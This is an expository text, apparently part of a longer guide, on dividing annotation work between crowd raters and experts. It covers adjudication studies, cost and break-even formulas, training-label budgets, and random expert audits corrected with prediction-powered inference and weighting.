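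The specialists also discovered that they had been using different rules. For one sign of swelling near the centre of the retina, some had counted deposits within twice the distance that others allowed. They agreed on more precise boundaries between the grades, and many of the disagreements then disappeared. So some of the benefit came from repairing the rubric. A project can get that benefit sooner if its experts discuss the first few dozen disputes together, add their conclusions to the rubric and then work alone.

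However, the 88.1% measures the three panelists' votes against a consensus they formed themselves, not against an independent truth. They also discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so anything all three missed went uncorrected. A separate group of three ophthalmologists reached 83.8% by majority vote, but that figure counts as errors any departures from conventions that the panel had worked out in private.

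*Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different panels would reach the same consensus. It compared one panel that met in person with four whose members took turns reviewing disputed photographs online. Each panel had three specialists and graded 499 photographs. According to the abstract, the online panels agreed with the in-person panel at kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. The two online panels that used a rubric based on visible features needed fewer rounds to settle a case.

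These figures are very high, so a panel's verdicts are unlikely to mostly reflect who happened to be on it. But the kappa used here penalises one-grade differences only lightly, and it covers all the photographs, including those on which a panel agreed from the start. Agreement on the disputed ones was probably lower. For most projects, the more useful finding is that experts can settle their disputes without being in the same room or even free at the same time.

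### Disagreements that survive discussion

Some panels never reach agreement. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied experts who divide overnight sleep recordings into sleep stages. According to the University of Waterloo, where the work took place, the study involved 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases. Adjudication significantly changed measurements that affect treatment, but some disagreements remained.

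An earlier experiment, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), looked more closely at which disagreements persist among crowd raters. The researchers recruited 316 Mechanical Turk workers. Some judged whether a product review was sarcastic, and others whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed their cases in writing over two rounds. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and gave the reasons for the disagreement. A case counted as resolved only if everyone still in the group chose the same label.

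Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the disagreement on subjectivity, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence. If everyone in a group called the case subjective, the odds of agreement were about one-ninth of those in a group where nobody did. But the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. An unclear definition is the easiest of the three causes to fix, since the expert can rewrite the rubric and return the item to the crowd.

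Workers who discussed their cases then gave more accurate answers on the sentences with known answers. A comparison group that saw how others had voted, but could not discuss the cases, showed no detectable improvement. That group had only 26 workers, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, the result suggests that reasons help more than vote counts, which is another argument for hiding the votes from an adjudicator and showing the comments later.

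When group members said the case needed someone with more expertise, the label they agreed on was more likely to be wrong. Raters could therefore discuss some disputes among themselves before an expert sees them, provided the form includes the option "someone with more expertise might see something I don't". If any rater chooses that option, the project should send the item to an expert, even if the group later agrees on a label.

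### Deference to senior members

A panel can also reach consensus because junior members defer to a senior one. The label then reflects one expert's opinion, even though the project paid for three. None of these studies varied the rank of the panel members, so they can't show how often this happens.

In Krause and colleagues' study, one specialist's first grades matched the final consensus at a kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the other two. That specialist may have been the most accurate of the three or just the most persuasive, and the published results fit either explanation.

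Schaekermann and colleagues gave their crowd workers pseudonyms and had them communicate in writing. They also tested for groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. Groups that started at two against one adopted the majority's label about half the time. This is weaker evidence that the procedure discouraged groupthink than the researchers took it to be, because the other half included cases that stayed unresolved, and nobody knows how often a group free of social pressure would have sided with its majority. The result also may not apply to experts whose careers depend on each other, as those of crowd workers who have never met do not.

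An older safeguard is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and a facilitator passes summaries of their reasons between them. It is easy to adapt to adjudication by having each expert record a verdict and a reason before seeing anyone else's, then read the others' reasons without names attached. The project can then count how often the panel adopts each member's first verdict when all the others initially disagreed with it. If the head of department usually wins such disputes but does no better than the others on gold questions, the panel is probably deferring to rank.

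### Keeping the original votes

A project that deletes the votes behind its final labels can no longer check its adjudicator. Without the votes, nobody could have discovered that the Cochrane crowd had flagged all eight of the lost studies, or calculated the break-even point for the semantic role data. The project also needs the votes to restore the crowd's labels if an adjudicator turns out to be unreliable, or to have applied personal values where the rubric gave no guidance.

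Disagreement between raters may also be useful. Cheplygina and Pluim (2018) argue in *Crowd disagreement about medical images is informative* that it carries information beyond the single consensus label per image that developers often use to train medical image classifiers. A user of the data might reasonably treat an "incorrect" label on a medical answer differently if all five raters rejected the answer than if three accepted it and an expert overruled them.

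The experts' arguments are worth keeping for training raters. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists. Those who saw both their own mistakes and the experts' discussions of difficult cases understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis significantly better than those who saw only their mistakes. The group was very small, and its members knew far more about eyes than a crowd rater would, but the material costs almost nothing once the experts have written it. *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that stores such arguments in a structured form. A smaller project can use a spreadsheet with one row per verdict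 and columns for the item, the person, the time, the label and the reason, as long as nobody overwrites a row.

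## Dividing a budget between crowd and experts

Rubrics, gold questions, escalation and second adjudicators all use the same pool of expert hours. To choose between them, a project team needs to know what a finished label costs and how much another hour spent on each would improve accuracy.

### The cost of one label

A hybrid pipeline's cost per item is

$$C = \frac{F}{N} + v\,p + e\,c$$

Here $F$ is the fixed cost of writing the rubric and training the raters, $N$ is the number of items, $v$ is the number of votes per item, $p$ is the price per vote, $e$ is the share of items escalated, and $c$ is the price of an expert review.

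The fixed cost includes training people the project doesn't end up using. In *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2019), raters wrote questions about a verb and marked the answers in a sentence. Each trainee worked for about two paid hours and needed half an hour of a trainer's time. The project trained 30 people and kept 11, so training took about five and a half paid hours and 80 minutes of the trainer's time for each rater kept.

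Suppose a medical project trains 30 people at the same rate. The raters earn $15 an hour, and the doctor who trains them and writes the rubric earns $100. If the rubric takes 16 hours, the fixed cost is $1,600 for the rubric, $1,500 for the doctor's training time and $900 for the trainees, or $4,000 in total. Each answer gets five votes at 25 cents, and a doctor's review takes three minutes and costs $5. The rubric and training reduce the share of escalated answers from 40% to 15%. (These prices and shares are invented.)

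| Cost per answer | 500 answers | 20,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and training | $8.00 | $0.20 |
| Five crowd votes | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Expert reviews (15% of answers) | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| **Total with rubric and training** | **$10.00** | **$2.20** |
| Total without them (40% escalated) | $3.25 | $3.25 |
| Doctor labels everything | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The rubric saves $1.25 per answer in expert reviews, so it pays for itself at 3,200 answers. It triples the cost of the small project and saves the large one about $21,000.

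That calculation treats all labels as equally good. If a wrong label costs the project $L$, and the share of wrong labels falls from $r_0$ to $r_1$ with the rubric, the break-even size is

$$N^* = \frac{F}{(e_0 - e_1)\,c + (r_0 - r_1)\,L}$$

where $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the shares escalated without and with the rubric. If the rubric halves the share of wrong labels from 10% to 5%, and each one costs $25, the break-even point falls to 1,600 answers. On the same terms, a doctor who labels everything and is wrong 2% of the time costs $5.50 per answer, slightly less than the untrained crowd's $5.75. The doctor is therefore the cheapest option up to about 1,800 answers, and the trained crowd is cheaper after that.

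Few projects know how much harm a wrong label does, but any project that decides how many items to escalate to experts is implicitly guessing, and it's better to write that guess down.

Reference answers need a separate calculation because an expert writes one per question, not one per answer. If a reference takes the doctor 15 minutes, it costs $25. Votes and reviews add $2 per answer, so the crowd is cheaper than the doctor only if at least nine answers share the reference. Paying for references therefore suits a benchmark on which many models answer the same questions, but would waste money on a log of patients' questions with one answer each.

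### What each correction costs

The vote counts that Wang and colleagues published for semantic role labeling can be used to calculate how quickly the return on expert time falls, which an average cost per label doesn't show. The table assumes that each review costs $2 and that the expert starts with the tasks on which raters agreed least. The total cost and accuracy also assume that the expert makes no mistakes.

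| Raters who agreed | Reviews per correction | Price per correction | Price if the expert is wrong 10% of the time | Total spent so far | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No majority | 1.0 | $2.00 | $2.22 | $68 | 89.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.1 | $6.11 | $8.80 | $624 | 92.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 7.3 | $14.53 | $53.17 | $1,496 | 95.2% |
| All 5 | 14.8 | $29.52 | Labels get worse | $5,098 | 100% |

Escalating every disagreement costs about $8 per correction on average, but each correction on the four-to-one tasks costs almost $15. If a wrong label costs $10, the project should stop escalating after the three-to-two tasks.

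The fourth column allows for new mistakes. An expert who reviews the 436 four-to-one tasks and is wrong on 10% of them removes 60 errors and adds about 44, which leaves a net gain of 16. Reviewing the unanimous tasks only helps if the expert is wrong on fewer than 6.8% of them. (A flat 10% is probably too harsh here, since many unanimous tasks are easy for experts too.)

With the cost of a mistake as the weight, the earlier formula for the benefit of escalating an item becomes a test of whether a review is worth its price:

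$$(q - a)\,L > c$$

where $q$ is the share of the crowd's labels in that group that are wrong and $a$ is the adjudicator's error rate on the same items. With a $2 review and a $20 mistake, the crowd has to be wrong at least 10 percentage points more often than the adjudicator. A perfect adjudicator passes this test on the four-to-one tasks, where the crowd is wrong 13.8% of the time. One who is wrong 5% of the time does not.

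A project can also reduce its need for experts by giving the crowd an easier job. *A Novel Workflow for Accurately and Efficiently Crowdsourcing Predicate Senses* (2020) added a stage in which raters only rule out wrong options, which they could do almost perfectly. The share of cases that needed an expert fell from 56% under earlier methods to 14%, and the labels were 93% to 95% accurate. At $2 per expert review, that saves an average of 84 cents per case, so the extra stage saves money overall if its crowd votes cost less than that.

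### Choosing each purchase by its expected benefit

The calculations above assume that the crowd has already voted on every item. A project could instead decide after each label whether to spend the next dollar on the crowd or an expert. Nguyen, Wallace and Lease (2015) tested this in *Combining Crowd and Expert Labels using Decision Theoretic Active Learning*, using abstracts for four medical reviews. Each abstract already had an expert's decision and five votes from Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers hid these labels and let a program "buy" them one purchase at a time.

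A crowd vote cost 1 unit and an expert label 100. The program could buy five crowd votes on a new abstract, or an expert label on one that the crowd had already judged. A classifier labeled all the abstracts that nobody had read, so every abstract had some label at every stage. The researchers measured the harm from wrong labels as

$$\text{loss} = \text{false alarms} + 10 \times \text{missed studies}$$

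because a review that misses relevant studies fails at its main purpose. The program started with crowd votes on 100 random abstracts and then repeated these steps:

1. Train the classifier on the labels bought so far, and use it to estimate how likely each unread abstract is to be relevant.
2. Estimate the crowd's error rates from abstracts with both kinds of label, and use them to calculate how likely each crowd label is to be wrong.
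3. Add up the expected loss over all abstracts, counting zero for those with an expert label.
4. For each possible purchase, calculate the expected loss after each answer it might bring, and average the results according to how likely each answer is.
5. Divide the expected reduction in loss by the price to get the purchase's score.
6. Pick a purchase at random, with higher scores more likely to win.

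Suppose the crowd rejected an abstract that has a 20% chance of being relevant. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so an expert label scores 2/100 = 0.02. If the crowd had instead accepted an abstract with a 20% chance of being irrelevant, the expected loss would be only 0.2 and the score 0.002. Early on, five crowd votes on a new abstract might improve the classifier enough to lower the total loss by 0.15, for a score of 0.03, so it is better to buy the crowd votes than the expert label on the rejected abstract. Once the classifier has learned most of what it can from the crowd, the same votes might lower the loss by only 0.05, for a score of 0.01, and it is better to buy the expert label.

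The random choice in the last step keeps the program from concentrating on one kind of abstract. It also lets the program correct for having bought labels for an unrepresentative sample of abstracts. Trying every purchase would take too long, so the program considers only the 100 least certain abstracts for each type of label and looks just one purchase ahead.

The study compared this method with buying only crowd labels, buying only expert labels, and escalating every abstract on which the crowd wasn't unanimous.

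| Review | Abstracts | Relevant | Result of the decision method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proton Beam (used in development) | 4,749 | 5.1% | Clearly better than the others |
| Appendicitis (used in development) | 1,664 | 14.5% | Clearly better than the others |
| DST (held out) | 8,071 | 2.3% | Best up to about 30,000 units, then slightly behind expert-only for a while, then level with it |
| Omega 3 (held out) | 5,774 | 5.3% | Best at first, then behind escalating disagreements for a while, then level with it |

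The researchers refined the method on the first two reviews, so the two held-out reviews are better evidence. On those, the method had an advantage only at small budgets. On DST, its lead ended once the budget reached the cost of 300 expert labels, enough for less than 4% of the abstracts.

Escalating every disagreement did poorly on Appendicitis and DST. Early on, it spent 100 units on each split vote, enough to buy crowd votes on 20 more abstracts. Near the end, the remaining errors included abstracts on which the crowd was unanimously wrong. On Omega 3, however, it was ahead for part of the time. Buying only crowd labels reduced the loss quickly on the development reviews, then stopped helping when the crowd's errors began to accumulate.

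Two of the assumptions favour the mixed approach. The first is the price ratio of 100, which compares a physician at $150 an hour with a crowd worker at $1.50. At a more decent $15, the ratio would be 10. The mixed approach still finished ahead at a ratio of 25 on the development reviews, but the study didn't test anything lower. The second is that missing a study is worse than a false alarm. When a missed study was penalised no more than a false alarm, other strategies were better for part of the budget.

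The researchers also assume that experts are never wrong. They scored all labels against the same expert decisions that the program could buy, so any expert label it bought was correct by definition. They defend this by citing agreement of 96% to 97% between expert screeners. However, two screeners who each picked 5% of abstracts at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Disagreement on 3% to 4% of the Proton Beam abstracts would affect 142 to 190 records, in a review with only 243 relevant ones. The researchers add that experts' mistakes are mostly false alarms, which would make them less harmful here. But experienced screeners can also make the more harmful mistake of rejecting eligible studies, as the Cochrane resolver did with eight.

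### What crowds and specialists cost in practice

Three studies report the costs of having both crowd workers and experts do the same task. Their "experts" were students with relevant training, who are cheaper than the doctors in the examples above.

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, had crowd raters judge whether 975 medical sentences stated that one thing causes or treats another. Fifteen raters judged each sentence at 5 cents apiece, which cost two thirds as much as paying one medical student. The study's CrowdTruth method keeps more of the raters' disagreement than a majority vote does. It scores each answer by dividing its votes by the square root of the sum of all answers' squared votes, and accepts every answer that scores above a threshold. For example, if 9 of the 15 raters tick "associated with" and 7 tick "causes"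 (they can tick both), the scores are 9/√130 = 0.79 and 7/√130 = 0.61. With a threshold of 0.6, the method accepts both answers, whereas a majority vote would reject "causes" because fewer than half the raters ticked it.

CrowdTruth reached an F1 of 0.908, compared with 0.895 for the medical students and 0.847 for majority voting. The difference from the students was not statistically significant. The researchers chose the threshold that scored best on these same sentences, and one of them settled the cases in which the crowd and the students disagreed. Majority voting did about as well as CrowdTruth when the students' labels were the standard. So the crowd probably matched the students, but the evidence that CrowdTruth beats majority voting on this task is weak.

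*Calpric* (Qiu, Lie and Austin, 2023) reports a much larger saving. It had ten crowd raters and ten law students label 600 passages from privacy policies, and accepted a group's label only if at least eight members agreed. An accepted label cost $0.92 from the crowd and $8.20 from the law students, with accuracy of 98% for the crowd and 99% for the students. These figures leave out the difficult passages on which too few members agreed, 19% for the crowd and 17% for the students, and someone would still have to label those.

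Few projects would pay ten law students to label the same passage. If all ten labeled every passage, as the eight-of-ten rule suggests, one student's label cost about 68 cents, compared with about 75 cents for ten crowd votes. A project that needed only one student per passage would therefore have saved nothing by using this crowd. The study doesn't report how accurate a single student was, so we can't tell which would have been better value.

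Qiu and colleagues also found that the task's design greatly affected its cost. In a small test on three policies, each accepted label cost $4.55 when crowd workers had to find the relevant sentences in a whole document. When a program picked out the passages for them, the cost fell to $0.87 and the accuracy of single labels rose from 55% to 78%.

The most recent comparison supports opposite conclusions depending on the counting method. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to no particular person or to one specific person. The annotators were 41 crowd workers who said they had expertise in English and seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes.

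| | Crowd workers | Local students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Cost per 100 labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Cost per 100 correct labels | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Cost per 100 usable labels | $93.33 | $68.75 |

The crowd cost less per correct label, but the students cost less when Hartmann counted only "usable" labels, those from workers who passed a filter. Of the 41 crowd workers, 23 failed it. But the filter first removed people who did badly on certain items and then kept only the more accurate half of the rest, so it had to discard at least half of the participants. It also kept only two of the seven students, yet Hartmann treated none of the students' cost as wasted. Under the rule applied to the crowd, the students would cost about $241 per 100 usable labels.

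The cost per correct label isn't a good guide either, because the project doesn't know which labels are correct. It needs to know the cost of reaching the accuracy it wants, including any extra votes. At these prices, two crowd votes cost more than one student's label, and a majority vote needs at least three.

| Study | Labels per item compared | Price of one crowd label relative to one specialist label | Total crowd cost relative to specialist cost |
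|---|---|---|---|
| Dumitrache and colleagues | 15 crowd, 1 specialist | 4% | 67% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 10 crowd, 10 specialist | 11% | 11% |
| Hartmann | 1 crowd, 1 specialist | 60% | 60% |

The third column is calculated from the published prices. Hartmann's study paid its crowd £15 an hour, which it describes as very high for the platform. Much of the saving people associate with crowds therefore comes from low pay. Project managers also have to consider language models, since the best one in the same study was 94.5% accurate, well above either group's average.

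### Labels for training a model

If the labels are only training data, a project can tolerate some wrong ones as long as the model learns the right pattern. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested whether it is better to buy many weak labels or a few strong ones, at notional prices of 10 cents per weak label and $1 per strong one. They trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels and then on strong ones, and measured its accuracy on yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. The next table shows the best mix they found at each budget, averaged over three tests.

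| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak | Approximate share of money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With a small budget, the project can't buy enough strong labels to teach the model much, so quantity matters more than quality. With a medium budget, it can buy enough weak labels that more would add little, so the rest is better spent on strong labels. With a large budget, strong labels alone are enough. Changing the price of weak labels had little effect on this pattern. More accurate weak labels did better on their own, and mixing them with strong labels helped less.

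In the medium range, using the strong labels on the examples the partly trained model was least certain about also helped slightly. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error, and it made no difference at $1,025 or above.

Larger models need fewer labels. On a test of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 strong labels were enough to bring out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but were not reliably enough for the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepts, so weak labels didn't help at any budget. Mallen and Belrose caution that differences in the training setup could explain part of this. Llama-3 and GPT-4o-mini are old now, and if the trend holds, a project that trains a current model on a task it can nearly do already may need very few labels, all from experts.

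The results apply to human crowds only by analogy, because the weak labels came from a small language model and the strong ones were the tests' own answers, which the study treated as correct. Several crowd votes on an item might remove errors that a single small model would repeat. There doesn't seem to be a published replication with human raters. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) studies how to divide a fixed budget between example answers for a model to imitate and judgements about which of two answers is better, but it doesn't compare cheap labels with expensive ones for the same task.

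### When each design wins

An all-crowd design makes sense when raters already have the knowledge the task needs and a mistake costs less than finding and correcting it. By the rule above, this means $(q - a)L$ is no greater than $c$ for any group of items. The design can also suit a small training budget, since using only weak labels worked best below about $100 in Mallen and Belrose's experiment. However, the crowd votes have to be cheap. At the prices Hartmann paid, one student's label costs less than a vote by three crowd workers.

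All-expert labeling is the better choice when there are too few items to justify the expense of a rubric and training, or when the crowd is often wrong even where it agrees. In the invented pilot of 200 medical answers described earlier, experts judged 21% of the crowd's acceptances and 23% of its rejections to be wrong. If a review costs $5 and a wrong label $50, a review is worthwhile when the crowd is wrong more than 10 percentage points more often than the doctor. A doctor who is wrong on fewer than 11% of the answers should therefore read all of them, which makes the crowd's votes an unnecessary expense, unless the vote splits identify a group of answers that can safely go unreviewed.

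A mixed design works best in intermediate cases, where there are thousands of items, votes are cheap, and errors are concentrated in a group that the project can identify and an expert can correct. In the semantic role data, the 312 tasks without four matching votes fit this description well, since a perfect expert would correct two errors for every five reviews, but the unanimous tasks fit it poorly. If the project only needs an overall score, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct, it may not need to correct individual labels, and a modest random sample of expert reviews can be enough.

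## Auditing the finished labels with a random expert sample

To correct an overall figure, such as the share of a model's answers that are false, a team has to know how far the labels are off on average. Adjudication can't measure this because it misses errors on which all the raters agreed, which made up 40% of the crowd's errors in Wang and colleagues' semantic role data. A random audit includes items with unanimous labels, so it covers these errors, as long as the expert labels the items without seeing the existing labels.

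### How many items to audit

If 5% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 60 random items contain no error is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So an expert who finds no errors in 60 items can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 5%. If an audit of *n* items finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level. This limit rises quickly once the expert finds a mistake.

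| Items audited | Limit with no errors | Limit with 1 error | Limit with 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

*SynthAVE* (2026) describes an e-commerce dataset that language models labeled. An audit of 100 items with unanimous votes found no errors, and the paper attributes all remaining errors, an estimated 2.1% of labels, to items with mixed votes. But a clean audit of 100 items is compatible with an error rate of up to 3% among unanimous items. If most items were unanimous, errors among them could roughly double the estimated total.

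Small audits are better for detecting a bad dataset than for confirming that a dataset is good. In the semantic role data, 6.8% of the unanimous labels were wrong, so an audit of 60 would have had a 98.5% chance of finding at least one error.

### Correcting the overall figure

The same sample can correct an overall figure. Suppose a crowd has labeled 10,000 medical answers and called 24% of them false. An expert reads 200 at random, of which the crowd had called 54 (27%) false. The expert finds 16 false answers that the crowd had accepted and accepts 4 that the crowd had called false, which brings the total to 66 (33%).

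The corrected figure is the crowd's average over all items plus the average difference between expert and crowd in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{\hat{Y}}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{Y}_s - \bar{\hat{Y}}_s)$$

$\hat{Y}$ stands for the crowd's labels (1 for false, 0 for correct) and $Y$ for the expert's. A bar marks an average, either over all items or over the audited sample *s*. In the example, the estimate is 24% + (16 − 4)/200 = 30%. The expert's labels alone would have given 33%, because the sample contained a higher share of bad answers than the full set. We can tell because the crowd rejected 27% of the sample but 24% of all items.

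The expert-only figure depends on how many false answers land in the sample. If the true rate is 30%, its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The corrected figure depends only on how many *disagreements* land in the sample. If expert and crowd differ on 10% of items, equally in both directions, its standard error is √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points. The expert would need 420 labels to get that precision without the crowd. (The uneven split in the example makes almost no difference to the standard error.)

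The project needs about 430 expert labels with the correction, or about 900 without it, for a margin of error of three points at 95% confidence. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning such studies.

The correction doesn't fix the unaudited labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which studied repeated judgements by language models, found that expert labels improved estimates of an overall rate most when the uncorrected model was unreliable, but didn't improve the model's ranking of individual items.

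### Weighting a crowd that is often wrong

If expert and crowd labels differ on 25% of items, the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is larger than it would be using the expert labels alone. With a true rate of 30% and disagreements equally common in both directions, this happens whenever the labels differ on more than 21% of items.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, $\lambda$, which controls how much the crowd's labels count:

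$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{Y}_s + \lambda\,(\bar{\hat{Y}}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat{Y}}_s)$$

The first term is the expert's average in the sample, and the brackets contain the crowd's average over all items minus its average in the sample. A weight of 1 applies the full correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the expert's labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, so the project can choose the weight that gives the estimate the smallest variance.

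For yes-or-no labels and a large dataset, you can estimate the best weight by taking the share of the crowd's "false" labels that the expert confirms and subtracting the share of its "correct" labels that the expert calls false. In the example, the weight is 50/54 − 16/146 = 0.82, and the estimate becomes 33% + 0.82 × (24% − 27%) = 30.6%.

The next table shows standard errors in percentage points for 200 expert labels, again with a true rate of 30% and disagreements equal in both directions.

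| Items on which expert and crowd differ | Experts alone | Full correction | Best weight | With best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| 42% (crowd guesses at random) | 3.2 | 4.6 | 0 | 3.2 |

The last column assumes that the project knows the best weight, but the project has to estimate it from the same 200 labels. With very few labels, the error in that estimate can cancel the gain. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, weighting helps only if the correlation between cheap and expert labels is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. With 200 labels the threshold is 0.07, far below the correlation of 0.40 in the 25% row. With eight labels it is 0.41, just above that correlation. These thresholds are rough for yes-or-no labels, which aren't normally distributed,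 but they are a reason not to correct a small subgroup with a handful of expert labels.

### From double sampling to prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have combined cheap and expensive measurements in this way for decades. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces the approach to Jerzy Neyman's 1938 work on double sampling, in which a researcher measures something cheap in a large sample and something expensive in a smaller one. In 1970, Aaron Tenenbein applied it to classification, estimating the true proportion by classifying every unit with a fallible device and a random subsample with an accurate one. He also worked out the cheapest combination of sample sizes for a given precision.

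Tenenbein's estimate is the expert's rate of "false" labels among items the crowd rejected, multiplied by those items' share of the full dataset, plus the same product for items the crowd accepted. For the medical answers, this is 24% × 50/54 + 76% × 16/146 = 30.6%, the same as the weighted correction with the weight estimated from the sample.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to machine learning, using a model's predictions as the inexpensive measurement. The method makes no assumptions about the model and also works for quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for a simple average, the formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. The weighted version is also a standard survey estimator.

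Mozer warns against using one correction for two groups that a project wants to compare. Suppose the crowd calls 24% of both model A's and model B's answers false, but experts would call 32% of A's and 28% of B's false because A's mistakes are more persuasive. A single correction of 6 points puts both models at 30%. A larger audit doesn't remove this bias, because the shared correction cancels out in the comparison. Each model needs its own random sample and correction.

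The audited items must also be new to the crowd. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses housing data to show that confidence intervals become too narrow when the same expert labels are used both to train a model and to correct it. An annotation project makes this mistake if it audits practice items or gold questions whose answers raters have already seen. Raters are more accurate on those items than on the rest, so the correction is too small.

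### Why escalated items can't replace the random sample

Adjudicated items make a poor audit sample because the project escalated them when raters disagreed, and crowds make more mistakes on such items. Suppose raters disagreed on 2,000 of the 10,000 medical answers, and an expert read all 2,000. The expert also read a random 200 of the 8,000 unanimous answers and changed ten labels to "false" and two to "correct".

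| | Disputed answers | Unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Read by the expert | 2,000 | 200 |
| Chance of being read | 100% | 2.5% |
| Weight (1 divided by that chance) | 1 | 40 |
| Net number changed to "false" | 280 | 8 |
| Weighted number | 280 | 320 |

The weighted changes add up to 600 answers, or 6 points, so the corrected figure is again 30%. Treating the disputed answers as a random sample would add 14 points and give 38%. Combining all 2,200 expert labels without weights would give 37%. Correcting only the disputed answers would give 26.8%.

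This is inverse-probability weighting. Each audited item stands in for the items that had the same chance of selection but went unread:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i + \sum_{i \in s}\frac{Y_i - \hat{Y}_i}{\rho_i}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $\hat{Y}_i$ and $Y_i$ are the crowd's and the expert's labels for item *i*, and $\rho_i$ is the chance that the expert reads it. As *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) sets out, the researcher has to control these chances, and none of them may be zero. Under a pure disagreement rule, a unanimous item has no chance of reaching the expert, so no weight can repair the sample. An expert who picks items that "look suspicious" creates a similar problem, because nobody knows what chance the other items had.

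The 1.4-point standard error in this example comes entirely from the unanimous answers, and each error the expert finds among them moves the overall figure by 0.4 points. For the disputed answers, the project should use the verdicts that adjudicators recorded before they read the raters' comments. Otherwise the correction applies different standards to the unanimous and disputed answers.

*Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen et al., 2022) describes a production system at Meta that samples content for human review at different rates based on a classifier's scores. The system keeps the sampling weights to estimate how common a type of content is.

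### When crowd labels are worth buying for one figure

So far the crowd's labels have been free, because the project had already bought them. If it only wants the overall figure, it has to decide whether to hire a crowd at all. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best mix of a cheap "weak" rater and an expensive "strong" one. If the weak rater labels every item, the strong rater should label a random share of

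$$p = \sqrt{\frac{k\,m}{v - m}}$$

where *k* is the price of a weak label relative to a strong one, *m* is the share of items on which the two differ (for yes-or-no labels), and *v* is the variance of the strong labels. In the running example, *m* is 0.10 and *v* is 0.21. If a crowd label costs 5% of an expert label, the expert should read 21% of the items, and the project pays 27% less than it would for the same precision from experts alone.

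The earlier medical example had five crowd votes at $1.25 and a doctor's review at $5, so *k* is 0.25. The formula then has the doctor read 48% of the answers, but it takes for granted that the project buys a crowd label for every one of them. A project that could skip the crowd should first check that

$$\left(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{k\,(v - m)}\right)^2 < v$$

which follows from the study's formulas for cost and error. The left side is 0.232 and the right side 0.21, so the mixed design costs 11% *more* than having the doctor label a random sample alone. The five votes would have to cost less than about 92 cents in total. The correction is therefore most useful to projects that need the individual labels anyway, for example to train a model.

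Angelopoulos and colleagues also let the chance of expert review vary by item. It should rise with the square root of the weak rater's expected squared error, and above a threshold the expert should read every item. If the crowd is wrong on 24% of disputed items and 6% of unanimous ones, the expert should read disputed items about twice as often, even though their error rate is four times as high. Sending every disputed item to the expert usually uses too much expert time on disputes if the aim is to estimate one overall figure.

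In a test that estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, this method needed about 40% of the strong-rater-only budget to reach a typical error of five points. But both raters were language models, and the weak one had been trained to predict the strong one's verdicts. Few crowds are that cheap or that well matched to their experts. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, varying each item's chance of going to the strong rater did little better than sending a fixed random share. The method also needs estimates of the raters' error rates. In these tests, they came from related data or from 200 examples that the strong rater had labeled in full, which is as many expert labels as the whole audit uses in the running example.

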